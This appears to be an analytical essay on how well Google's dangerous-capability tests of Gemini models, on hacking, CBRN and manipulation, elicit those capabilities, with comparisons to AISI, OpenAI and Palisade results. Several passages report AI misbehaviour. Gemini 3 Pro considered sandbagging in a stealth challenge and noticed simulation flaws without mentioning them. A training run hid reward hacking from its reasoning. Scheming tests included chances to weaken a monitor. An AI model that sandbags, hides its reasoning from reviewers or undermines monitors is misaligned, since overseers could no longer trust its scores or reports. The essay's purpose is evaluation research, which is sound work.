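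AISI has used a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" to study the effect of longer runs. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes the simulation as a 32-stage attack that begins with reconnaissance and ends with control of the whole network. AISI calls the stages "steps", but each can take many commands. It estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Nobody defends the network, and the agent faces no penalty for setting off alerts.

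The models came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens. Four slightly older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex, had 10 or 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million, so their results at the larger budget are less certain. Two much older models had no runs beyond 10 million tokens.

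Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It finished in 3 of its 10 runs and averaged 22 of the 32 stages. Opus 4.6 came next, with an average of 16. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. With only 10 runs each, chance could easily produce the difference between three and six.

According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a budget of 10 million, every model would therefore have scored zero completions, including the version of Mythos Preview that finished most of its runs at 100 million. Google reports this kind of score for whole attacks, counting a challenge only if the model completes it from start to finish.

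By a rough calculation, 40 steps would normally use far fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI counts the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, and an agent normally rereads its growing record at every step. If each step adds the same amount of text, 40 steps use about 820 times that amount (1 + 2 + … + 40). To reach 30 million tokens, each step would have to add nearly 37,000 tokens, or roughly 27,000 words, which is far more than most commands return.

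AISI's publications differ somewhat on whether progress levels off as the token budget grows. In its first evaluation of Mythos Preview, AISI reported that the model was still improving at 100 million tokens and expected further gains beyond that. McFadyen and colleagues later examined five models and found that Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 Codex were still improving at 100 million tokens, while Sonnet 4.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview had leveled off. The team thinks Sonnet 4.5 probably leveled off because it had reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview because it was already near the end of the attack.

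The test for leveling off was very sensitive. The team called a curve flat if it grew by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens between 50 and 100 million tokens. With 32 stages and five runs, one extra stage in one run raises the average by 0.6 points, or about two points per tenfold increase. So a model counted as level only if none of its runs completed another stage in the second half of the budget. The evidence that bigger budgets help is solid, but this measure is of little use for predicting how much a model would gain from a budget of 200 million tokens.

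### Shorter hacking tasks

Google's version 1 challenges each test a single skill, so AISI's suite of narrow tasks is a closer match for them than a whole network. In the study with Irregular, there were about 8% of AISI's tasks that models solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. An evaluator who starts from a small budget can therefore raise the score with relatively few extra tokens, but each further gain of that size takes about twice as many extra tokens as the last.

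AISI kept such long runs going with compaction, in which software shortens the earlier record so that the agent's memory doesn't fill up. A large token budget helps little without something like this. AISI can't say exactly how much of the gain comes from the scaffold and how much from the model, but newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold.

AISI also converts its results into time horizons like METR's, but for an 80% success rate. For the best models in *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from about 2 to 14 hours. The estimated trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A small fixed budget is therefore bad for a safety buffer like Google's, because it makes the current model look weaker and can make progress look slower.

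Longer tasks need more tokens even when the agent works efficiently. AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of its own hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, and found that the tokens needed rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. An hour-long task takes an agent millions of tokens, and a week of work would take billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are also the most like a real attack.

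### How to split a budget

More tokens don't always help. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems, McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled a budget of 16 million tokens and gained 0.3 percentage points. METR quadrupled Claude Code's budget, and its results barely changed. AISI suspects that the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work and recover from mistakes, which is usually possible in hacking because the agent can see whether an exploit runs.

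McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. They left out the hacking tasks, so the closest available results are from the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. With a total of 10 million tokens, ten short runs produced at least one success on 72% of tasks, and one long run succeeded on 66%. Below a total of about 5 million, the long run did better because each short run had too few tokens to make much progress. For Opus 4.6, the long run did better even at 10 million.

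This suggests that testers should first make each run long enough and then add attempts. Google moved in that direction with Gemini 3 Pro, which had fewer but longer runs than 2.5 Pro. We can't tell whether the runs were long enough without knowing the limit on their length. A sensible check would be to double that limit on the hard challenges and see whether the model solves any more of them.

### What Google reports about extra computing

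The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, gives no attempt count, step limit or token budget for the hacking tests. It does say that Google DeepMind ran the tests with and without Deep Think mode, which gives the model extra reasoning. After taking the cost of the extra computing into account, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think. Even at "high levels of inference", it showed no sign of greater hacking ability in this mode.

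This is some evidence that Google wasn't overlooking an easy way to raise scores, and it concerns Gemini itself, which AISI didn't include in its experiments on the simulated network. But an agent that reasons ten times as long before each command still runs out of steps at the same point, and AISI's gains came from letting agents continue their attacks for longer. "High" is also vague. Both 10 million and 100 million tokens would count as high by older standards, but only the larger budget was enough to finish the attack on AISI's network.

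Google's allowance for cost is reasonable, since an attack that costs more than hiring a skilled hacker adds little danger. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It starts high when runs are too short to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that will fail anyway. The lowest point is roughly what an efficient attacker would pay per success. A model that solved a challenge once in 75 runs at $10 each would have a cost per success of $750, which could still be much cheaper than an expert's time.

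## Refusals, fine-tuning and deliberate underperformance

A model with good tools and plenty of time can still score well below its ability. It may refuse the task, or do it badly because its developer never trained it on anything in that format. It may also sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming because of something it has inferred about the test.

Testers can avoid refusals by using a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it turn down harmful requests. They can fine-tune the model on similar tasks so that the format no longer lowers its score. To catch deliberate underperformance, they can read transcripts for signs of it and train the model to score as high as possible. If the score jumps after a little training, the model probably already had the ability.

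### How refusals lower a score

Even a model that refuses only some of the time can score too low on a test. Suppose a model would solve a hacking challenge in 5% of its attempts if it always tried. It would have a 98% chance of at least one success in 75 attempts, the number Google gave Gemini 3 Pro. If it refuses nine times out of ten, its success rate falls to 0.5%, and its chance of at least one success falls to 31%.

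Refusals lower success rates more on long tasks. If each command carries a 2% chance of refusal and a single refusal ends the attempt, the model gets through 40 commands 45% of the time but through 100 commands only 13% of the time. Google doesn't say how it handles refusals, but its harness may reduce this effect, because a plain refusal would presumably trigger the same retry as a malformed tool call.

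An outright refusal is easy to spot in a transcript, but it is harder to notice when a model answers and leaves out important details, because the answer looks the same as one from a model that doesn't know them.

It is hard to tell from Google's CBRN results for Gemini 3 Pro whether the model lacked dangerous knowledge or withheld it. Google's safety rules prohibit answers that give concrete help with an attack, but allow answers that are abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. In the tests, the model's answers to open-ended questions were generally accurate but added little to what is on the web, and they lacked the detail an attacker would need. A model that didn't know the details would answer this way, but so would one that knew them and had learned Google's rules well.

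There is some evidence against the second explanation. When experts questioned the model on nuclear topics, its answers were generally accurate and actionable, though not novel, so any safety training in the tested version hadn't removed all practical detail. For biology and chemistry, Google could settle the matter by asking a helpful-only version the same questions. If those answers were just as short on detail, the model probably lacked the knowledge.

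### Which versions Google tested

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) comes closest to showing whether the tested model had been trained to refuse help with weapons. In the CBRN passage, the company says it ran the capability tests "without the mitigations that are now in place". Those mitigations include changes to the model itself as well as to the system around it, so the tested version may have lacked some or all of that training.

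But Gemini models also go through ordinary safety training, and the note doesn't make clear whether the tested version had gone through it. Google DeepMind reports that Deep Think sometimes refused harmless requests and scored 9.9% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a measure of following instructions while remaining safe. If the tested version also refused harmless requests, this could have lowered its scores somewhat. Refusals didn't block everything, because the model still gave experts enough help to reach the CBRN alert threshold.

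For Gemini 3 Pro, Google doesn't mention a helpful-only version. It lists safety fine-tuning among the model's guardrails but doesn't say whether the tested versions had it. Outside testers, at least, seem to have used a version with fewer safeguards, since Google calls their results a baseline for judging how safety will improve "as we deploy further mitigations". The model solved 11 of the 12 hard hacking challenges, so refusals can't have been much of an obstacle there. They could have mattered more in the longer whole-attack challenges, where it solved none of the 13.

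Google hasn't disclosed whether it used helpful-only versions of these two models. It may have done so, since a company that trains its own models can easily make such versions, and Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on safety recommends testing a model whose safeguards don't limit it. Whether Google did this affects how much readers can trust a low CBRN score.

Other developers have been more explicit about which model versions were tested. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's comparison of AI companies' safety practices, lists helpful-only versions in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7 for CBRN, AI research and manipulation. Meta used a helpful-only version of Muse Spark to test for chemical and biological risks. OpenAI gave outside researchers versions of GPT-5.5 that refuse less, both for hacking and for biology and chemistry. For the dangerous-capability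 tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the index describes the tested version only by whether Deep Think mode was on.

Removing a model's refusals can change it in other ways, so the helpful-only version isn't necessarily stronger than the ordinary one. The safest course is to test both and keep the higher score.

### Fine-tuning a model for the test

Even a fully cooperative model can do badly at an unfamiliar kind of task. A model that has rarely worked in a fixed routine like the one in Google's hacking harness will make clumsy mistakes that better hacking knowledge won't prevent.

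Testers can train the model in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it worked solutions and adjust its weights to make it more likely to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model tries the tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Reinforcement learning doesn't need worked solutions, but the model learns little from it if none of its attempts succeed.

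Some of this happens in ordinary training. Google DeepMind trained Deep Think on examples of tool use, so the model was already familiar with calling tools, but a long attack on a computer network may have been new to it.

Google doesn't mention fine-tuning for dangerous tasks in its accounts of the tests of Deep Think or Gemini 3 Pro. This omission is more informative than the one about refusals, because Google lists additions for Gemini 3 Pro as small as a tool for reading long files, and fine-tuning would have been a much bigger part of the effort. It seems more likely than not that Google didn't fine-tune that model for dangerous tasks, although this is only an inference.

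OpenAI took the opposite approach with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Anyone can download the models' weights and train them further, so OpenAI's researchers tried to do what an attacker would do (Wallace et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They trained the model to stop refusing, then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. The biology training used tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. The hacking training used capture-the-flag challenges in a coding environment.

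The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" danger level in both areas. In biology, the fine-tuned model did only slightly better than other open-weight models. These results are much stronger evidence that the model lacks dangerous capabilities than a low score without fine-tuning would be, because the researchers used a method that a capable attacker would probably choose.

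The case for fine-tuning Gemini in the same way is weaker, since Google keeps the weights private and an attacker would have to steal them first. But Google uses its tests to decide how well to protect the weights, and a thief with enough computing power could repeat everything OpenAI did. If Google doesn't fine-tune, it has no direct measurement of what the thief's fine-tuned model could do.

Heavy fine-tuning can add skills the model didn't have before, which leads to the objection that fine-tuning doesn't measure the model at all. The objection matters less for a risk assessment than for a scientific study, because an attacker who holds the weights can use a skill whether the training revealed it or created it. Testers only need to keep the training within what such an attacker could do.

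### Experiments on hidden abilities

Testers usually can't check whether their elicitation worked, because nobody knows the model's full ability. Some researchers have solved this by building models with hidden abilities. They know what is hidden, so they can measure how much each method recovers.

Greenblatt and colleagues built an early set of these models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained the models to use certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the abilities without the password. The models' scores with the password showed how much there was to recover.

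Supervised fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered the locked ability, even when all the demonstrations came from a restricted part of the subject. Fine-tuning on one locked skill could also unlock others, including some locked with different passwords. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably.

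Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) made the problem harder in *The Elicitation Game*. Besides ordinary password-locked models, they built models using circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is missing, so that it can't easily produce a good answer. They tried to recover the hidden abilities with better prompts, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes the model's internal signals while it runs.

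On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, while steering failed. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability from the circuit-broken models. Combining methods generally helped, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can do it.

The difference between the two tasks matters for Google's tests because hacking is much closer to writing code than to answering multiple-choice questions. A prompt that nudges a model in the right direction may be enough when it only has to pick a letter, but writing a working program requires a long series of correct choices. Google's published elicitation for hacking consists of prompts, tools and extra attempts. These experiments suggest that such methods are the most likely to miss a hidden ability in long tasks.

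The models in these studies are artificial, though, because researchers trained the locks into them. A few examples may undo that training more easily than they would undo a problem that arose by itself. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their models differ from cases where elicitation fails naturally. It's also harder to provide good demonstrations when the hidden ability exceeds what human experts can do, which is more likely now than it was in 2024.

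Google already has some suitable demonstrations in the transcripts from the 11 hard challenges that Gemini 3 Pro solved at least once. It could fine-tune the model on the successful attempts and then run it on the challenges it had failed. Google would have to leave out the two challenges where the model found an unintended shortcut, because training on those might teach the model to look for shortcuts. A large improvement would show that the original scores were too low. No improvement would strengthen the evidence that the model lacked the ability, but wouldn't prove it.

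### Google's checks on Gemini 3 Pro

For Deep Think, Google DeepMind sampled transcripts to look for failures caused by the test setup and for reward hacking. It found no invalid experiments, but it doesn't describe a search for deliberate underperformance. Three months later, Google reported such a search for Gemini 3 Pro. It ran automated checks in every risk domain, and staff also read transcripts for machine learning R&D and misalignment.

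This was in addition to the automated screening of agent transcripts for 12 kinds of failure. Google names only three of the 12, and refusals may be among the other nine.

Google found no deliberate underperformance, but it did find some transcripts in which Gemini 3 Pro showed clear awareness of being in an artificial setting. In an easier version of the "Max Tokens" challenge, the model wrote of the instructions, "This is likely a test of my ability". In another challenge, it detected that the time stamp on an email it had just sent didn't match the clock. It treated this as a probable flaw in the simulation and carried on without mentioning it.

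One stealth challenge gave the model a secret goal and a warning that it would be stopped if its outputs looked suspicious too often. The model considered "sandbagging" by finishing only its ordinary tasks, then rejected the idea and kept pursuing the secret goal. Google is right not to count this as deliberate underperformance on the test, but the example shows that the model can think of the strategy without a tester suggesting it.

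Awareness of being tested can also lower a score when the model is trying its best. In a challenge with a faulty calculator, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that in "these environments" it's usually best to accept a tool's strange results, since a later check might depend on them. If the challenge rewards noticing and fixing the fault, which seems likely, the model would lose points by trying to guess the expected answer. Checking the model for bad intentions wouldn't catch this kind of mistake.

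### What a transcript check can rule out

Reading transcripts works well for catching underperformance that the model writes about openly and often. If reviewers would recognize every case and find none in 300 transcripts, the true rate is probably below about 1%. If they would recognize only half of cases, the limit rises to about 2%. Google doesn't say how many transcripts it checked, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation for Gemini 3 Pro.

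People checked the AI research and misalignment tests for deliberate underperformance, but the CBRN and hacking tests got only automated checks. Human readers with the right expertise may help most in the CBRN tests, because a detail missing from a chemistry answer is harder to notice than an agent abandoning a working plan.

All of this also depends on whether the model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing. Google rated 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts as comprehensible and 99.85% as informative about the output. Google also says it didn't reward or penalize the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, apart from a length penalty and some minor exceptions. This makes the transcripts more trustworthy, because training put little pressure on the model to hide anything. But a comprehensible and informative transcript can still leave out one of the model's reasons for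 its answer.

Google has since measured what can go wrong when training does put pressure on the reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the result from the Gemini 4 Argon report. In a small training run that wasn't part of any released model, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with it became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. A reviewer who relied on the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that reward hacking was declining.

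This was reward hacking, not deliberate underperformance, and Google avoided most of this pressure with Gemini 3 Pro. But Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any other current model, as measured by a benchmark that didn't exist when Google released the model. A clean transcript from Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore weaker evidence than one from a model without this ability, though the ability doesn't mean that Gemini 3.1 Pro uses it to hide anything.

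Google could also argue that its models have no motive to underperform. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes tests that gave Gemini 3 Flash, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro chances to pursue hidden aims, such as by weakening a system that monitors models like them. None of the models schemed without special prompts. When prompts encouraged a model to act on its own initiative but gave it no hidden goal, scheming was rare and appeared with only some of those prompts.

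Google reports that outside testers found a substantial tendency toward strategic deception in Gemini 3 Pro in certain limited circumstances. Google judged severe harm very unlikely because the model wasn't good enough at stealth and situational awareness. That argument is partly circular, because the evidence for it comes from tests on which a deceptive model could also hold back. It still has some merit, because a model that is bad at stealth would probably leave signs of underperforming, and Google looked for such signs and found none. But the low scores and the lack of signs both depend on how the model behaved in the same kind of test.

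A model can also underperform without a secret plan to do so. Developers train many models to be wary of helping with weapons or hacking, which is the kind of help that dangerous-capability tests require. A model might refuse openly, or it might put in less effort without saying so.

A search for scheming could miss a model that behaved like this. Further training might not fix the problem unless it rewarded success on the tasks where the model was holding back.

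Google could look for this effect by presenting the same hacking challenge as a test of dangerous abilities in some attempts and as routine security practice in others. A clear difference in success rate would reveal a problem even if nothing in the transcripts looked suspicious. The comparison would miss a model that underperformed equally under both descriptions, so it would work best alongside fine-tuning.

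Google has begun to give deliberate underperformance more space in its reports. For Gemini 3 Pro, it covered the subject in a short passage on correctness checks and in an appendix. The Gemini 4 Argon report has a separate section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance within the CBRN assessment. A year earlier, Google's staff had not read CBRN transcripts by hand to check for either.

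## Tests led by people: weapons knowledge and manipulation

Most of Google's CBRN and manipulation tests need people to talk with the model and to judge whether its answers were dangerous. In a hacking test, software gives the model its instructions, and the result depends on whether the model captures a flag. The person talking to the model does much of what a scaffold does for a hacking agent by choosing the questions, noticing when an answer is vague or wrong, and pushing for more.

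This kind of effort is hard to measure. Ten hours with a chemist who uses the model every day will probably bring out more than ten hours with one who has just started using it. The number of testers also matters, because people think of different approaches. Suppose each expert has a 20% chance of finding a line of questioning that draws out something dangerous. Three experts working separately would all miss it 51% of the time, and ten would all miss it 11%.

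### Multiple-choice questions

One part of the CBRN testing is automated. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry, asked each question several times with the answers shuffled, and reported the share of correct responses. Shuffling keeps a bias, such as favoring the first option, from distorting the score, and repetition reduces the effect of chance.

In the hacking tests, more attempts can raise the score because one success is enough. Here they only make the average more precise. A user could get somewhat more out of the same model by taking a vote. If the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and its answers are independent, the most common of nine answers will be right at least 73% of the time. (Voting makes things worse on questions the model usually gets wrong.)

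Google treats a low score as an indirect sign that a model is less likely to help an attacker. It considers a high score much weaker evidence of danger, because an attacker needs more than this kind of knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro improved significantly on LAB-Bench, which covers biology research skills, but not on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows, however, that models quickly approached perfect scores on most published tests of this kind. Models took longer to do well on the virology test, but in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). A company could use these tests to help rule out danger while models scored below experts, but now it has to rely more on tests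 with people.

### Open-ended questions and expert red-teaming

Google's open-ended questions cover different kinds of attackers, resources, equipment and intended harm. Some are single questions, and others are "static" exchanges of several turns, which presumably means that the testers write the follow-up questions in advance. If so, models are easier to compare, but testers can't ask for a step that an answer leaves out, as a real user would. That is a serious limitation, because missing detail was one of Google's main reasons for judging that the answers wouldn't help an attacker enough.

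In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help out of the model. They design a scenario and break it into stages, each with a short summary of what someone could learn from the internet alone. They then try to get answers that would help a specified kind of attacker more than the summary would. Google reports that Gemini 3 Pro gave minimal uplift in all four chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) domains, mostly by saving time in gathering public information.

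Uplift is how much more the model helps than the web does, so the result depends on how much effort experts put into using each. They will tend to find little uplift if they spend a day on the web summary and an hour with the model, and a lot if they do the opposite. They also have to guess what someone with much less training could do with each answer.

Google doesn't say how many experts took part, how long they spent, or how practiced they were at prompting Gemini. It also doesn't say how much work went into the web summaries or how often the experts disagreed. Readers therefore can't tell whether "minimal uplift" reflects a week of work by twenty skilled people or an afternoon of work by two people.

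Anthropic has published more than Google about how it designs its tests. In Anthropic's trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and a control group had only basic internet resources. Google's reporting gaps also extend beyond red-teaming. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) uses the Gemini 2.5 Pro report as an example where more information about human expert baselines would help readers interpret a score.

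Google also brought in outside testers. In their chemical and biological exercise, Gemini 3 Pro could save time for technically trained users, but it gave less trained users little help and was sometimes worse than no help. A result for one group of users can therefore be wrong for another. The radiological and nuclear testers rated the model's potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four levels. Google found both results consistent with its own.

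Red-teaming results are also hard to compare between models. If experts found more uplift in a newer Gemini model than in Gemini 3 Pro, the newer model might be more capable, or the testers might have been more persistent. The same team would have to run the same scenarios on both models to tell which.

### The wet-lab trial

Even a perfect written answer may not help someone who can't carry it out. Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge that people mostly learn by practice, such as how to handle equipment or recognize a failing culture. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google therefore also considered preliminary results from a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories, a nonprofit now called Active Site. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google belongs to, coordinated the trial and helped pay for it.

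*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the full results. The team recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

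Participants had five tasks, all with harmless materials: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. They got goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was success at all three of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, which together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

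| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| Estimate for a typical task of this kind | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

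The main result shows no benefit from AI, but the interval includes both a large loss and a large gain. The significant result for regular attenders is suggestive at best, because the team looked at several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons. The last row comes from a statistical model that pools all five tasks, which the team chose after seeing that few people had finished.

The AI group's advantage was clearer on measures of partial progress. When Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group did better on 21 of them. Participants with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

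The trial was too small for a success rate this low, because the team had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 outside superforecasters and specialists, whose forecasts were also too high, at about 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group.

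Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By a rough calculation, it would need about 300 people in each group to detect a doubling four times out of five. The trial is good evidence against the huge effects some people feared, but poor evidence that AI gave no help.

The trial is even weaker evidence about Gemini 3 Pro. Participants could switch freely between Gemini 2.5 models and models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so there is no separate result for Gemini, which accounted for about a third of the tokens. Google acknowledges that the trial used an earlier Gemini and calls the results "a useful signal", but it lists the trial among the evidence that Gemini 3 Pro wouldn't give an attacker significant uplift.

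### Whether novices show a model's typical use or its ceiling

Everyone in the trial had four hours of general training in using AI models before the team assigned the groups. The training covered prompting, checking for made-up answers and uploading documents and images, but it used no examples from the study, and participants got no further guidance afterwards.

Many people in the AI group used the models lightly. The group averaged 23 prompts a day, but 40% of its members never uploaded an image, even though a photo of a failing culture might have helped the model find the problem. The heaviest user used about 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks. AISI's hacking agents could use 100 million in one run, although the two counts may not include the same things. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group's confidence in the models fell over the course of the study.

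How much people used the AI, measured in tokens or images, didn't predict who would succeed at cell culture. But people who are stuck may ask more questions, so better use might still have helped. On the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong supplies. An expert might have caught these mistakes, but a novice had little basis for doing so. AI users placed their first orders sooner but were no quicker to order the right materials.

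*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is a useful comparison because its participants worked only on a computer. The researchers tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the web (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also scored higher than experts without AI on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

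The models working alone often did even better than the group using them, although some participants had experience in prompt engineering. Zhang and colleagues conclude that users weren't getting the models' best contributions.

Together, these studies suggest that physical laboratory work is a large obstacle, since AI helped novices much more with computer tasks than with work in the lab. They also suggest that novices leave some of a model's ability unused. It is unclear how much this lowered success in the wet lab, because no trial has compared novices with well-practiced AI users on the same laboratory tasks.

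So the wet-lab trial shows something close to typical use by beginners, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. Typical use is still relevant to Google's CBRN threshold, because the threshold concerns attackers with low to medium resources, many of whom would be amateurs. But a determined amateur could spend months learning to use the model, work evenings and weekends, and adopt better tools as others built them. The trial's participants couldn't study the subject outside their sessions.

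Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants didn't have to find a laboratory or buy materials, the tasks were separate, and the AI companies' safety classifiers were off. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR, says it isn't yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

A better test of the most that AI could help would add a third group with several weeks of practice using AI for unrelated laboratory work. The control group would need the same laboratory practice without AI. Otherwise, the trial couldn't separate the effect of better prompting from that of better laboratory skills. A commenter on *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an online discussion of the results, suggested recruiting PhD students or postdocs. That would test something different, because people with so much training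 can already do much of the work without AI.

Such a trial would be expensive, but Google could afford it. The completed one cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and the bigger obstacles were time and finding capable staff. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The METR article therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the cheaper tests, without delaying each release to run one.

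The best-of-N rule from the hacking tests would be no use here, because people in both groups completed the core tasks and each group would count as having "solved" them. To measure uplift, testers have to compare how often people in each group succeed. This requires many more people than the number of attempts needed to find a single success.

### Manipulation

Google's manipulation tests separately measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques and whether they work. Google measured frequency by having Gemini 3 Pro talk to another chatbot that played a person making a decision, and by examining conversations from its study with real people. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help the user decide.

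To see whether manipulation worked, Google recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. 421 of them talked to a model that had been told to persuade them of a particular position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Google measured people's opinions before and after, and whether they were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

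Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro both beat the flashcards on most measures. Google found no significant difference between the two models, and neither came near the alert threshold.

The newer model may still have been more persuasive. Google's description doesn't make clear whether 421 people talked to each model or were split between the two. If 30% of people signed a petition after talking to the older model, the difference between the models would have to be about 13 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it with about 210 people per model, or about 9 points with 421 per model. The study would usually miss a gain of 5 points, which could matter a great deal across millions of conversations.

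Google made a real attempt at elicitation here by giving the model orders to persuade and a list of techniques, which makes it closer to what a propagandist would use than an ordinary chatbot is. But Google describes only one type of adversarial instruction and doesn't say whether its testers compared different versions. They could try twenty versions on small groups, then test the most persuasive one on a larger group of new participants. A new group is needed because the best result in the small trials will be partly due to luck.

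Google describes a test with a single conversation of several turns, while its threshold concerns changes in belief "over the course of interactions with the model". Longer contact could make manipulation more effective, because a scammer or recruiter might talk to someone for weeks, remember that person's fears and return when they are lonely. It could also make manipulation less effective, because people may become more suspicious over time.

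Fine-tuning would be the most thorough method. Testers could reward a model for how far it moved people's opinions, which could teach it approaches that nobody had thought to put in a prompt. Simulated users would make this cheaper, but the model might learn to persuade chatbots instead of people. Google does not report testing a version of Gemini 3 Pro fine-tuned for manipulation, so its study gives little idea of how much an attacker could gain from fine-tuning.

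Ethics also limits how hard testers can try. An ethics committee can approve one conversation with a consenting participant about a petition, but it would probably, and rightly, refuse to approve weeks of effort to ruin someone's finances or draw them into extremism. The outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro used about 75,000 prompts to study radicalization and threats to democracy, but they measured how often the model gave harmful responses, not whether those responses changed anyone's mind.

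For Gemini 4 Argon, Google expanded its account of manipulation from about three pages to fifteen, of which less than one is about elicitation.

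## Higher results obtained by others who tried harder

Researchers have sometimes got far higher scores on a test than the people who first ran it. Such a gap shows under-elicitation only if the same model attempts the same tasks under the same scoring rules, and only the elicitation changes. If the model is also newer or the tasks are easier, those differences account for part of the gap.

Even a fair comparison can mislead if an attacker couldn't make the same extra effort, or if that effort raises scores only on the tasks the researchers practiced on. So what the researchers changed matters, as well as how much the score rose.

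### Palisade and the InterCode-CTF benchmark

The most direct challenge to a Google DeepMind score came from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities. Its paper *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that solved 81 of 85 tasks (95%) on InterCode-CTF, a set of capture-the-flag challenges from a practice site for high-school students. In Google DeepMind's 2024 pilot, Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81 (30%, though Palisade gives 29%).

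The number of tasks differs because both teams left out some of the original 100. Palisade dropped 12 that needed unavailable internet resources, two that needed vision and one whose answer no longer matched the website it came from. According to Palisade, Google DeepMind dropped these and seven more. That would leave 78 tasks, not 81, so there must be a small error somewhere. It makes little difference to the comparison, because even if Gemini 1.0 had solved all of the seven tasks that only Google DeepMind dropped, it would have scored 31 of 85, or 36%.

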